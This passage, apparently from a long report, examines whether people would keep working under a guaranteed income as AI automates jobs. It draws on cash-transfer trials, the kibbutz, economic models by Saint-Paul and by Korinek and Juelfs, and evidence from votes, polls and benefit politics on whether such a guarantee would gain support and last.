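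In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues report that the payment reduced the share of people in work by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less and earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, a fall of 5–6%. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents, so most of the money went on spending rather than free time. (Articles about AI and basic income, such as Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, still quote an older estimate of 1.3 to 1.4 hours.)

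At the same rate, the worker in the example would respond to her 600 by working roughly eight fewer of her 160 hours and earning about 96 less. That is a small reduction in return for a guarantee, but the effects grew over the three years, and recipients used the extra time mainly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues also asked detailed questions about job quality and found no improvement, although supporters of basic income often hope that people will use the security to find better jobs.

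Finland's trial in 2017 and 2018 tested the substitution effect instead. The government picked 2,000 unemployed people at random and replaced their benefit with a basic income of €560 a month, about the same amount after tax. They no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the money if they found one. Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen calculate in *Removing Welfare Traps* (2021) that someone who took a job paying €2,000 a month lost 43% of the wage to taxes and withdrawn benefits, compared with 66% under the old benefit. This made the job worth about €460 a month more.

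In the first year, recipients worked only 1.5 days more than the comparison group, who averaged 49 days, and the difference could easily be chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefit, which affected the comparison group more. Verho and colleagues suggest that many participants lacked the skills for jobs that paid enough for them to benefit from the change. A third had only a basic education. Recipients kept using employment services at a high rate when they no longer had to, which is some reassurance about idleness, although those programmes also paid supplements.

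The German trial comes closest to a guarantee of necessities. For three years from June 2021, a charity paid each recipient €1,200 a month, just below the official poverty line for a single person. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 recipients with 1,580 people who got no payment. The project's official page, DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, lists 122 recipients in all. The participants were 21 to 40, lived alone and were not unemployed at the start.

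Employers' records showed no effect on whether people had a job, but the sample was small. Bernhard and colleagues can rule out only changes in employment of more than 5 percentage points in either direction, so a fall of 4.1 points, as in the American trial, would fit their data. Recipients reported working about 1.3 hours a week less, and about 3% of them switched to part-time work. The state lost around €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance, or 7.5% of the payment, though this estimate is also imprecise.

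| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on employment | Effect on weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, United States, 2020–23 | 1,000 | $1,000 a month for three years | −4.1 points | 1 to 2 fewer |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 | €560 a month for two years, in place of benefit | +1.5 days in the first year, not significant | Not measured |
| Germany, 2021–24 | 107 | €1,200 a month for three years | None, within 5 points either way | 1.3 fewer |
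| Average of 30 American pilots | About 10,800 | About $600 a month | +0.8 points | Not compared |
| Average of the four largest of those pilots | 5,964 | $400 to $1,000 a month | −3.2 points | Not compared |

### Why the American pilots disagree

At least 122 guaranteed-income pilots began in the United States between 2017 and 2025. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew 2026), an American Enterprise Institute working paper, covers the 30 that assigned people at random and published results on employment, including the OpenResearch trial. The average pilot raised employment by 0.8 percentage points, but the results ranged from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20.

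Much of that range is probably chance, because half the pilots had 151 recipients or fewer. If a pilot compares 150 recipients with 150 other people, and half of each group would have jobs anyway, chance alone will often produce a gap in employment of 6 percentage points, and occasionally one of 11. The four pilots with at least 500 recipients had much more consistent results, and on average they reduced employment by 3.2 points.

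Dropout may be part of the reason the small pilots lean towards better results, a pattern that chance does not explain. On average, 37% of participants were missing by the end, and in Los Angeles, which had the most recipients, 55% were. If recipients who found jobs were more willing to answer the final survey than those who did not, a pilot would look more successful than it was. The OpenResearch trial kept 96% of its participants to the end and also used official earnings records, so its result deserves more weight than the average of the 30.

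The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that helped to fund some early pilots, reviewed more than 40 pilots in *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) and reached the opposite conclusion, that cash strengthens employment. It based this partly on a substantial rise in full-time work in nearly 60% of the programmes. But the review counts a pilot with a hundred recipients the same as one with three thousand, and it includes pilots that did not assign people at random. Most pilots also ran while the country was recovering from the pandemic, when many people would have found work anyway.

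Corinth and Mayhew convert the results into an elasticity, the percentage change in employment divided by the percentage change in household income. In the four largest pilots it averages −0.18, so a payment that raised income by 10% would reduce employment by 1.8%. Nobody has tested much larger sums, but if the same rate held for them, a payment that doubled a household's income would cut employment by 18%, and most people would still work.

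### What a temporary trial cannot test

People in a trial know the money will stop. Someone who gives up a career for three years of $1,000 a month may struggle to get it back, so it makes sense to keep the job. A permanent payment is also worth far more, adding up to $480,000 over forty years, compared with $36,000 for a three-year trial. A person who spread the trial money evenly over a forty-year working life would have only $900 more a year and would hardly change their hours.

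Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients spent nearly all the money each month or used it to work less, much as they might if the payments were permanent. This weakens the objection that the payments were temporary, although the fear of losing a career would remain.

Trials are also too small to affect the wider economy, since employers do not notice when a thousand people scattered across two states work less. If a whole country worked less, employers might raise wages to attract workers, which would limit the fall in work. But people could also work even less than in the trials, because being idle is less embarrassing when the neighbours are idle too. These trials also did not tax participants to pay for the guarantee. None of them paid enough to cover necessities for a typical recipient with children, so most recipients were still working partly to pay the rent.

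The evidence on permanent payments is mixed. Corinth and Mayhew cite one study of Alaska's yearly dividend that found no effect on work and another that found a modest reduction. Payments from casino profits to members of the Eastern Cherokee did not reduce parents' employment. Both payments are small compared with the cost of living. Large sums seem to have a larger effect, since American lottery winners earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of income from their winnings. But lottery winners are an unusual group, and they can afford luxuries without working. People guaranteed only necessities would still have a reason to work, because they would need to earn money for luxuries.

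### Equal sharing in the kibbutz

Members of Israeli kibbutzim lived for decades under a much stronger guarantee. Pioneers founded the first kibbutz in 1910 and most of the others in the 1930s and 1940s. Members owned everything in common, ate in a shared dining hall and received equal shares of the community's income regardless of how much they produced. In effect they faced a 100% tax on earnings, so both of the usual disincentives applied fully.

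Equal sharing on the kibbutz lasted for most of the twentieth century, although *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality-Incentives Trade-Off* (Abramitzky 2011) explains why an economist would not expect it to. The ablest members can earn more elsewhere and have a reason to leave, while people with poor prospects have a reason to join. It lasted partly because founders and many of their successors believed in it, and because people in a small community can see who is shirking. It also helped that members who left could take no property with them and that newcomers had to pass a trial period, as Stanford Magazine describes.

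In the mid-1980s a debt crisis hit some kibbutzim much harder than others, which let Abramitzky test how much wealth had held them together. In *The Limits of Equality*, he found that the most productive members were the most likely to leave. Richer kibbutzim lost fewer people and stayed more equal, because members who left had to give up their share of the common wealth.

Many kibbutzim then gave up equal sharing. According to a summary published by the Cato Institute, members began to receive wages in line with those outside and paid a kibbutz tax of 20% to 50% on each extra shekel. The tax guaranteed a minimum income to older members and those on very low wages. This is close to an arrangement in which everyone has necessities and people work for luxuries. Abramitzky and the economist Victor Lavy found that pupils who spent more of their school years under the new pay rules did better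 in their final exams. Three years of cash payments could not have revealed this change, because it depends on what children expect their adult lives to be like.

Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and other colleagues used 25 years of surveys to show that members became more favourable to both unequal wages and the safety net after the reform. The researchers attribute this to higher living standards and a stronger work ethic.

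A country with a guarantee would lose a smaller share of its skilled people than a kibbutz does, because emigrating is harder than moving to Tel Aviv. But under high automation the most productive assets would be machines, and their owners might move them, or their profits, abroad more easily than a kibbutz engineer could move house. A fund that every citizen owned would give people a reason to stay, as common wealth did in the richer kibbutzim.

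### Richer buyers and labour-intensive luxuries

The trials and the kibbutz suggest that most people would keep working for luxuries if the work paid reasonably well. Whether it paid that well would depend on what customers wanted.

Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (2023) finds from American household spending records that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce. Economic growth therefore raises demand for workers, because people shift their spending towards these as they grow richer. In Hubmer's model, this roughly offset the replacement of workers by cheaper equipment until about 1980. Since then, replacement has had the larger effect, and labour's share of income has fallen.

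If the pattern continued under high automation, the wealth that machines created would flow back to people as wages. But Hubmer's data cannot separate a taste for human work from a taste for things that machines are bad at. A restaurant meal takes a lot of labour today because robots do not yet cook and serve well. High automation would separate the diners who want a human waiter from those who only want the food, and the old spending figures do not show how many there are of each.

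### Nostalgic jobs

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that employers give to people simply because they are human, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers. These jobs would depend entirely on customers who value having a person do the work. They set three conditions for such jobs to support wages.

For people to find work providing human services, customers would have to be able to tell a person from a machine. A robot priest that understood human feelings better than any person might pass as human, and could make a few deliberate mistakes to seem convincing. Customers would also have to keep preferring the person when the machine did the job better. A machine judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, so insisting on a human could mean accepting worse verdicts. Finally, customers would need enough income, from whatever source, to pay for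 human services.

Psychologists have tested the first two conditions on a small scale. In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that people felt more heard after reading a reply written by AI than one written by a person, but felt less heard once they learned that AI wrote it. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline reported in 2023 that people rated AI's advertising and persuasive writing above that of human experts, but rated the experts' work more highly when told that a human had produced it. So people place some extra value on knowing that a person did the work. But the experiments measured feelings and ratings, and a customer who prefers a human counsellor may not prefer one at fifty times the price.

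Chess is a more encouraging case, because people still watch and pay human players even though computers have played better than any human since the late 1990s. The audience is interested in what a person can do. The same holds for sport and probably for live music. These fields employ few people, though, and a handful of stars earn most of the money.

The condition about income matters most if a few people own the machines. Suppose a town has 100 people. Ten own the machines and receive 5 million a year each. The other ninety own nothing, though their necessities are guaranteed.

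| Share of their income the owners spend on human work | Total wages | Average for each of the ninety |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500,000 | 5,600 |
| 5% | 2,500,000 | 27,800 |
| 20% | 10,000,000 | 111,100 |

The ninety would also buy from one another. If they spent half of their wages on each other's haircuts and concerts, total wages would double. Their standard of living above the guarantee would still depend on the tastes of the ten owners. They would get work from an owner who wanted a human chef, but not from one who reinvested everything in more machines.

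### Wages when machines can do everything

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models wages in an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Restrepo separates work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or doing research, from work that growth can continue without, which might include live theatre. In the model, as computing power expands, machines take over all the work that growth depends on, while people may keep some of the rest.

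A person's wage then settles at the cost of the computing power that could replace them. Output keeps rising as owners add computers, but pay no longer rises with it, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Suppose output per person is 60,000 and wages are 40,000. If output rises a hundredfold to 6 million and wages stay the same, labour's share falls from 67% to 0.7%.

Labor could receive a tiny share of income without wages being tiny. A person earning 40,000 in that economy could buy far more machine-made goods than the same income buys today, and could afford many things now considered luxuries.

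Korinek and Juelfs are gloomier because they allow for the machines themselves to get cheaper. If the cost of a machine that can do a worker's job halves every two years, the number of years before it falls below the cost of keeping a person alive is

years = 2 × log₂(cost of the machine ÷ cost of subsistence)

In about 40 years, a job that takes a billion-dollar machine to do today would become uneconomic for a person with a subsistence cost of $1,000. This differs from the "lump of labour" fallacy because jobs would still exist, but they would not pay enough to live on.

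Some economists object that comparative advantage will protect people. A country that is worse at producing everything can still gain by trading, because its richer partner also gains by concentrating on what it does best. Korinek and Juelfs reply that trade theory takes each country's workforce as given, whether or not wages cover workers' living costs. An employer can build another machine instead of hiring someone who costs more than they produce.

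This reply is right for an economy without a guarantee. With one, the state already covers people's necessities, so a job that paid 50 cents an hour would no longer leave anyone hungry. People could take it if they wanted the money, but it is unclear whether they would bother.

Korinek and Juelfs's model gives an answer that depends on the size of the guarantee. Suppose a person values spending beyond necessities and free time equally, in the sense that 1% more of either is worth the same. Then

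share of time worked = ½ × (1 − payment in excess of necessities ÷ earnings from working all the time)

If necessities cost 1,000 a month, the results are as follows.

| Monthly payment | Share of time worked if working all the time pays 4,000 | Share of time worked if it pays 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | Cannot survive |
| 1,000, just enough for necessities | 50% | 50% |
| 1,200 | 47.5% | 25% |
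| 3,000 | 25% | 0% |

In the model, a guarantee that covers only necessities never removes the wish to work, because a person with no luxuries values the first few very highly. With a payment only a fifth larger, a 90% fall in wages roughly halves the work people do. The model leaves out bus fares and tiredness, so real people would stop working sooner. But it suggests that willingness to work and demand for work are connected. The trials measured how people respond to extra income when jobs pay ordinary wages, and the same people might respond very differently if a day's work bought only a cup of coffee.

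Korinek and Juelfs argue that a society with productive machines should phase out work, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, because those people gain most from free time. They point out that many welfare systems instead push the least productive people into jobs.

### Who would get the luxuries

If human work earned very little, requiring people to work for luxuries would in practice reserve most luxuries for the owners of capital. In the town of 100, if the owners spent 1% of their income on human work, each owner would have about 900 times what a worker earned, without having to work for it. The arrangement's appeal rests on the idea that people who want more than the basics should contribute more, but the owners would be exempt.

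How much this matters depends on prices. If machines made pianos and holidays almost free, 5,600 a year might buy plenty of both. But scarce things, such as well-placed homes and the time of the best human performers, would go to the machines' owners. People outbid for a home with a view by someone who had inherited a data centre would reasonably question whether luxuries were a reward for work.

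One possible response is shorter hours, which Keynes and Gorz both proposed. Suppose customers in the town want as much human work as 30 people can do in a 40-hour week. Ninety people could share that work by doing about 13 hours each. Everyone would then have a way to earn, but the total paid for human work would not grow, unless perhaps limiting hours made human work scarcer and raised its price. Korinek and Juelfs expect generous transfers to raise wages in this way, by letting people hold out for better pay. The effect would disappear where customers were happy to switch to a machine.

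Governments could instead reserve some rewards for human activity. They might pay people to coach children's football, study, look after a neighbour or make art, and let only this money buy certain scarce things, such as a few weeks in a flat by the park. Owners could then not use their profits to outbid everyone else for these things. Russell's doubts about officials apply here, because somebody would have to decide which activities counted. Officials would also have to check that people had done the work themselves. A student could have a machine write an essay, but it would be harder to have one run a football session.

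Such payments would be easiest to justify where the activity also benefits other people, for example by building friendships among neighbours. Korinek and Juelfs accept this reason for encouraging work, and also accept encouraging it where people underrate how much a daily routine helps them. But they doubt that a society could easily agree on the size of these benefits, and they expect people to find better ways of getting them in the long run. They prefer an unconditional income that leaves people free to choose work for its own sake. Once machines can do the jobs, a job guarantee has the same difficulty as payments for activity.

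If these replies failed, the remaining way to spread luxuries would be to spread the capital.

### What would settle each half

A convincing test of willingness to work would give everyone in several randomly chosen towns, including the well paid, enough for necessities for at least fifteen years, and would fund this by taxing the residents. The most useful measure would be employment among those who left school during the trial, since they would have grown up expecting the payment. If they took jobs nearly as often as young people elsewhere, the wish for luxuries would be a sufficient incentive. If their employment kept falling, a country would need higher pay for necessary jobs or some duty to do them. The closest trial so far is a charity's twelve-year one in Kenyan villages, where early results showed no fall in total work, but the payment was about 75 cents a day.

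Researchers could test the demand for human work by offering customers the same lesson, counselling session or taxi ride from a person or a machine of equal quality, charging real money, and widening the price gap over time. If rich customers kept choosing the person when the human version cost ten times as much, nostalgic jobs could support many people's wages. If most of them switched to the machine when the human version cost only twice as much, Hubmer's pattern would probably not survive automation.

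Robotaxis already provide a natural test in several cities, where it would cost little to track how many passengers pay extra for a human driver. A fall in drivers' pay while the number of journeys rose would be a better sign of trouble.

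## Who would support a guarantee, and whether it would last

If pay for human work collapsed, most people would live on a guarantee that somebody else paid for. The French economist Gilles Saint-Paul has shown that the need for customers would give the owners of machines a reason to pay for it less often than optimists expect. Optimists often argue that owners would pay willingly because a business needs customers, and they usually cite Henry Ford, who raised his workers' wages and sold them cars.

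### Owners who need customers

Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models an economy in which business owners, whom he calls oligarchs, hold all the political power. People buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, starting with the most basic and stopping when their money runs out. A good's rank is its place in that order, so necessities have low ranks and luxuries have high ones.

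One owner controls the modern way of making each good, which is cheap per unit but needs skilled staff to run it. Anyone can make the same good by an older and more expensive method. The owner therefore charges exactly what the old method costs, since competitors would undercut a higher price. AI then replaces the skilled staff. Owners save their salaries, but the middle class disappears, and everybody is left with the same income from unskilled work. The state can tax profits and share out the revenue equally, which amounts to a basic income. The highest-ranked good that people can afford is then

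highest rank = L ÷ (O × (1 − t) + N × t)

where L is income from unskilled work, O and N are the costs of making one unit by the old and new methods, and t is the tax rate on profits. Suppose L is 1, O is 1 and N is 0.5, so that owners make 0.5 on each unit they sell.

| Profit tax | Payment to each person | Highest rank people can afford | Owner's profit per unit after tax | All owners' profit per customer after tax |
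|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One-third | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The payment is larger than the first round of tax. At a 50% tax rate, the state first collects 0.25 per person and pays it out. People spend it on goods they could not afford before, and the makers of those goods earn 0.125 in profit. The state takes half of that profit and pays it out again. As this repeats, the payments add up to 0.33 per person.

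The maker of good 0.5 wants no tax, because everybody buys its product anyway and a tax only reduces its profit. The maker of good 1.2 sells nothing without a tax, because people run out of money at rank 1. It prefers a rate of one-third, which gives people just enough to reach its product. At 50% it would have the same customers but keep less from each of them.

Governments may not be able to collect that much. If the state could tax profits at no more than 25%, people could afford goods only up to rank 1.14, and the maker of good 1.2 would have no customers under AI. That maker would rather ban or restrict AI, so that skilled staff kept their salaries and went on buying. Saint-Paul calls this policy post-Fordism. He finds that when a single owner decides policy and the state can tax enough, that owner is better off allowing AI and paying a basic income than banning AI.

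The result changes if owners can offer money to a policymaker who takes the best total offer. At a tax of one-third, each maker of goods up to rank 1 loses 0.17 per customer, for a total of 0.17. The makers of goods between ranks 1 and 1.2 gain 0.33 each, but there are far fewer of them, so their gains total only 0.07. The makers of necessities can therefore outbid them, and the tax falls to zero. Owners as a group lose from any payment they fund. At a tax of one-third, they hand over 0.20 and people spend all of it on their goods, but the extra goods cost 0.10 to make, so owners lose 0.10 overall.

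Saint-Paul adds that if makers of necessities expect popular pressure to force a high tax once AI arrives, they will pay politicians to block AI instead, while makers of luxuries will welcome it. If owners value staying in business for its own sake, those facing ruin will offer politicians more, which can also be enough to keep AI out.

### How far the model reaches

Workers in the model have no power by assumption. Saint-Paul notes that a worker who decided policy would vote for a positive tax. In the example, the best rate for workers would be close to 100%, because owners in the model keep producing even when their profits vanish. So the same economy can have no redistribution or nearly complete redistribution, depending on who decides policy.

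In the model, owners keep every gain from AI. If competition instead brought prices down to the new cost of 0.5, people could buy everything up to rank 2 without receiving any payment, as much as they could buy under a 100% tax.

Makers of necessities can ignore their customers' incomes only because unskilled work still pays 1. Under high automation it might pay almost nothing, and then the maker of good 0.5 would need a guarantee as much as anyone. The model has no way to fund one in that case, because its only taxable profits come from selling to workers. In a real economy, the state could tax owners' wealth, or firms that sell to other firms.

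Unlike Saint-Paul's owners, real owners also hold shares in many companies at once. Someone with a stake in both the bread maker and the yacht maker cares about total profits, which fall as the tax rises. Diversified ownership would therefore give the rich less reason to support redistribution, even without any lobbying.

Some business people support basic income. The New York venture capitalist Albert Wenger belongs to Wirtschaft für Grundeinkommen (Economy for Basic Income), a coalition featured in Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *We need to stop competing with machines and start complementing them*. But the best-known supporters have been technology investors, whereas the model would predict support from sellers of ordinary luxuries, so wanting customers is probably not their main motive.

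A 2024 vote in Oregon fits the model somewhat better. Voters considered a 3% tax on large companies' sales in the state, which would have paid each resident about $1,600 a year, and grocers campaigned against it. The evidence is weak, though, because grocers make only a few cents of profit on each dollar of sales, so a tax on sales hits them especially hard.

### What voters have said

Voters have usually rejected basic income when asked to decide on it. More than three-quarters voted no in Switzerland's 2016 referendum, Nicholson notes in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, an opinion article for the London business paper City AM.

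| Vote | Proposal | Share against |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, June 2016 | Basic income for everyone, with the amount left to parliament | 77% |
| Oregon, November 2024 | About $1,600 a year for every resident, from a tax on large companies | 78% |
| Hamburg, October 2025 | A trial with about 2,000 people | 63% |

The Hamburg result is the most discouraging for supporters, since the city's voters refused even a trial. But none of the three votes tested opinion under high automation, because nearly everyone who voted lived in an economy where most adults could find work.

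Basic income gets more support in polls than in ballots. In 2016 the European Social Survey asked about a basic income that would cover essential needs, replace many other benefits and be paid for by taxes. Support ranged from about a third in Norway to about four-fifths in Lithuania. It was generally lower in countries with generous benefits, including Switzerland, perhaps because people there had more to lose if the payment replaced those benefits. In a 2020 Pew poll of Americans, 45% favoured $1,000 a month for every adult and 54% opposed it. Two-thirds of people under 30 were in favour, while 72% of those over 65 were against. Older Americans already receive something close to a basic income from Social Security, the public pension.

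Free services are popular where they already exist. In the 2023 British Social Attitudes survey, about nine in ten people said the National Health Service should be free when they need it, and about eight in ten said it should be available to everyone. This is good evidence that people will defend a free service they know, but weak evidence of whether they would vote for free food or rent.

Most people also like the idea that recipients should work. In February 2025 the health research organisation KFF found that 62% of Americans supported a work requirement for adults with Medicaid health cover. Support fell to 32% once interviewers explained that most recipients already worked and that many could lose their cover over paperwork. Since opinion shifted this much within one interview, campaigners on either side could shift it too. High automation might weaken support for work requirements,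 since it is harder to blame people for being idle when there are no jobs, but today's polls can't show whether it would.

### What governments have said

Three politicians in office moved slightly towards basic income in 2026. One was Jason Stockwood, the British investment minister, who told the Financial Times in January that the government would have to think carefully about how to "soft-land" industries that disappear, with "some sort of UBI" and a way for people to retrain throughout life. According to *Musk's fantasy for a future where work is optional* (Rogelberg, 2026), he had earlier suggested taxing technology companies to pay for it. Nicholson thinks the idea is politically impossible in Britain. She estimates that giving every adult about £400 a month, the basic rate of the main working-age benefit, would cost over £200 billion a year. That is a gross cost, but taxes would still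 have to rise a great deal.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said in March that basic income could be part of the answer to AI's effects on jobs. He added that people need a purpose and would go mad if they stayed at home watching videos, according to the news site osna.fm. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* reports that by October he had dropped the term "unconditional basic income" as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept. He would tax the revenue from AI, but would spend the money on retraining.

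On 2 November a journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz whether Germany would need a basic income if AI eliminated jobs. His party's standard answer is no. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* reports that Merz instead said he had always had reservations about the idea and saw many drawbacks, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germany would have to think about such questions in the coming years. The newspaper's headline described this as sympathy for basic income, but his remarks are weak evidence of that because he committed only to considering the question.

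But in the 2025 election campaign Merz called for abolishing the Bürgergeld (citizens' benefit), Germany's means-tested payment to people out of work, and said this would save billions of euros. In one poll, 68% of respondents agreed with his party that the benefit gave unemployed people too little incentive to look for a job, according to OSW (2026), a research centre in Warsaw.

Stockton, a poor city in California, gave more than 100 residents monthly cash for two years under Michael Tubbs, who was then mayor. Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, writes that cities in 35 states followed, and that Republicans then tried to ban such programmes. Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa and South Dakota have banned them. Some Democrats also dislike the idea. Nicholson reports that Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary who runs an AI-industry initiative on the future of work, has likened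 UBI to "the end of America".

### Benefits for everyone and benefits for the poor

Supporters of UBI and of universal basic services often argue that a benefit lasts longer if everyone receives it, because the middle class will defend something it uses. The Swedish sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme gave the best-known version of this argument in 1998. They called it the paradox of redistribution because it implies that the countries that target their spending most narrowly at the poor help them least.

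If a country spends 1% of national income only on the poorest fifth of its people, they receive the full 1%. If it spends 10% on equal payments to everyone, the poorest fifth receive 2%, before the taxes they pay. A universal programme therefore helps the poor more if voters will support a budget more than five times as large, even though most of the money goes to other people.

Korpi and Palme classified the pensions and sickness insurance of 18 rich countries, and compared incomes in 11 of them using data from the mid-1980s. Poverty and inequality were lowest in Finland, Norway and Sweden, where everyone belonged to one system and higher earners received higher benefits. They were higher in Australia, which relied on means tests. They were also higher in countries such as Britain that paid everyone much the same modest amount, because better-off people bought private insurance on top and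 lost interest in the public scheme.

This last finding is a problem for a guarantee limited to necessities, a point supporters of UBI sometimes forget when they cite the study. A flat payment just large enough for food and rent resembles the British system more than the Swedish one. The Swedish system also depends on earnings, which few people would have under high automation.

Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist repeated the comparison in 2013 with 25 countries and data from the 2000s, and found that the paradox had largely disappeared. The countries that redistributed most combined high spending with a fair amount of targeting. Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël replied in 2018 that such studies measure where the money ends up instead of how governments design the programmes. For example, unemployment insurance open to every worker looks targeted because people who lose their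 jobs become poor. When they measured design across 20 countries between 2000 and 2011, more universal systems again redistributed more. The disagreement is partly over definitions, and neither result shows cause and effect, because countries with strong labour movements may choose both universal benefits and high spending.

Support for a programme depends heavily on who receives it. In 1996 the US Congress replaced its cash benefit for poor families with a fixed grant to the states, and it has not raised the main grant for inflation since. The old benefit reached 68 of every 100 poor families with children in its last year, and its successor reached about 21 by 2020. But means-tested health care and tax credits for low-paid workers grew greatly over much of the same period. Robert Greenstein, who founded a Washington research centre on poverty, reviewed this record in 2022 and found that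 means-tested programmes had often expanded, but that cash for adults out of work was a notable failure.

Congress cut Medicaid and food assistance in July 2025. It also required many adults on Medicaid to work or study for 80 hours a month, starting in 2027. The same law gave people aged 65 and over an extra tax deduction of up to $6,000.

Britain provides a closer test, because its governments have restricted two benefits that had been universal. In 2024 the government limited a winter fuel payment, which had gone to about 11 million pensioners, to the poorest 1.5 million or so. After a year of protests and bad local election results, it restored the payment to about nine million. An earlier government withdrew child benefit from higher earners in 2013, and that change has largely survived. Universality alone therefore did not protect either benefit from cuts.

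Even a universal, equal payment can shrink. Alaska's governor halved the state's oil dividend in 2016 to help close a budget gap, and legislators have since set the amount each year, often well below what the legal formula would give. Residents have kept their right to the dividend, but the same money also funds schools. Cuba's ration was also universal, and it ended when food ran short.

### People whose work nobody needs

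A more serious doubt is whether governments would still have a reason to pay for benefits. Employers have had to bargain with workers who could strike, and governments have needed workers' taxes and, in wartime, their service as soldiers. Under high automation, most people would have nothing to withhold that owners or the state wanted. Gorz had the same worry about an income paid with nothing required in return.

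The worry also applies to Korpi and Palme's explanation. Korpi argued in other work that unions and their allied parties built the generous Nordic systems. If so, the middle class may have preserved universal benefits only where organised labour had already won them.

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, raises the same problem from the owners' side. She told Rogelberg that those who gain from AI may later ask "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" Nobody yet knows who will gain, so people who could end up on either side have a reason to agree to share. That reason disappears once they know whether they gained or lost.

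Oil states are the nearest thing to an experiment, since their governments are funded by oil and need little from most citizens' labour. Saudi Arabia has long used oil revenue to pay for generous benefits and public jobs. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, it tripled its value-added tax to 15% and suspended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees, and its citizens, who have no say in national policy, were not consulted. Norway's government also gets part of its revenue from oil, yet its benefits have remained generous, and its citizens can remove a government that cuts them. But Norway was a democracy with strong unions before it found oil. A country that automated before building those institutions might not be able to build them afterwards.

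Pensions are the best evidence against the pessimists. Retired people cannot strike, but they do better than almost any other group that lives on public money. Since 2011 the British government has, with one exception, raised the state pension each year by whichever was highest of price inflation, earnings growth and 2.5%. While Germany's government attacked the citizens' benefit, it proposed, according to its website, to add a compulsory savings-based pension to the existing one and to reduce the incentives to retire early. Pensioners may dislike the reduced incentives, but the plan would change pensions without abolishing them.

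Disability payments are a harder test, because disabled people are fewer and many have never had jobs and so cannot strike. In 2025 the British government planned to tighten the rules for its main disability benefit, but it dropped the change after more than 100 of its own members of parliament threatened to vote against the plan. It still roughly halved a separate health payment for most new claimants. So people without any power in the workplace can sometimes protect a benefit.

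How far these cases carry over depends on why they work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and they can say that they have paid for their pensions. Almost everyone expects to become a pensioner, and working people would otherwise have to support their own parents. Under high automation, people who relied on a guarantee would still have votes if democracy survived. A claim based on past contributions would last for the generation that had worked and then run out, unless the public came to see the machines as a common inheritance, as Van Parijs proposes. People would have even more reason to expect to need support themselves, since almost anyone could lose a job to a machine.

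Voting also protects people only from their own government. After 2010 Greece cut its pensions repeatedly because its foreign creditors insisted, and pensioners' votes did not prevent the cuts. A country whose machines belonged to foreign companies could be in a similar position. Trammell and Ho's case for control of capital is based on this kind of worry.

### Where to draw the line, and when

A guarantee that stopped at necessities would be easier to pass. The British surveys on poverty found wide agreement on a small core of necessities, and no luxury would win nearly as much agreement. Voters also seem to prefer giving goods to giving money. In a 2022 survey experiment, the American legal scholars Zachary Liscow and Abigail Pershing found that people supported more redistribution when it came as necessities than when it came as cash.

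A guarantee set at the level of necessities would also win the support of some producers. Suppose wages vanished in Saint-Paul's example and every good cost 1 per unit of rank. A guarantee worth 1 would pay for everything up to rank 1, and the makers of those goods would depend on it. The maker of good 1.2 would get nothing from it, and would support the scheme only if it were worth 1.2. Bread makers would therefore switch from opposing the guarantee to supporting it, but would have no reason to want it higher.

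The history of American food assistance suggests that such alliances can last a long time but not forever. From 1973 Congress put food stamps in the same bill as farm subsidies, so members from cities and farming areas needed each other's votes. In 2025 it passed a law that cut food assistance and increased farm subsidies, which showed that farmers could get their subsidies without supporting food assistance.

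Drawing a line between necessities and luxuries would weaken the coalition behind a guarantee if better-off people saw the guaranteed goods as something for others. They would pay for their own food and housing, notice mainly the taxes, and be open to complaints about what recipients buy, as in the disputes over buying soda with food benefits. Korpi and Palme found this weakness in flat benefits generally. It would matter less if automation were complete. In the town of a hundred people where ten own the machines, the other ninety would live on the guarantee, so most people would benefit from it.

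The danger comes before that. If AI had taken the jobs of twenty people in the town and left seventy others at work, the seventy would decide what the twenty received, and today's polls suggest that they would want conditions attached. The cuts could then be in place by the time the seventy lost their own jobs. This is a good reason to introduce a guarantee early. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), a post for a network of basic-income supporters, reports that Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, the charity that helped to run the German trial, also recommends this, so that people have a secure base before a crisis in the labour market. It also gives the German employment agency's forecast that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and that a similar number may appear. On that forecast most Germans would still be working, so the early stage could last a long time.

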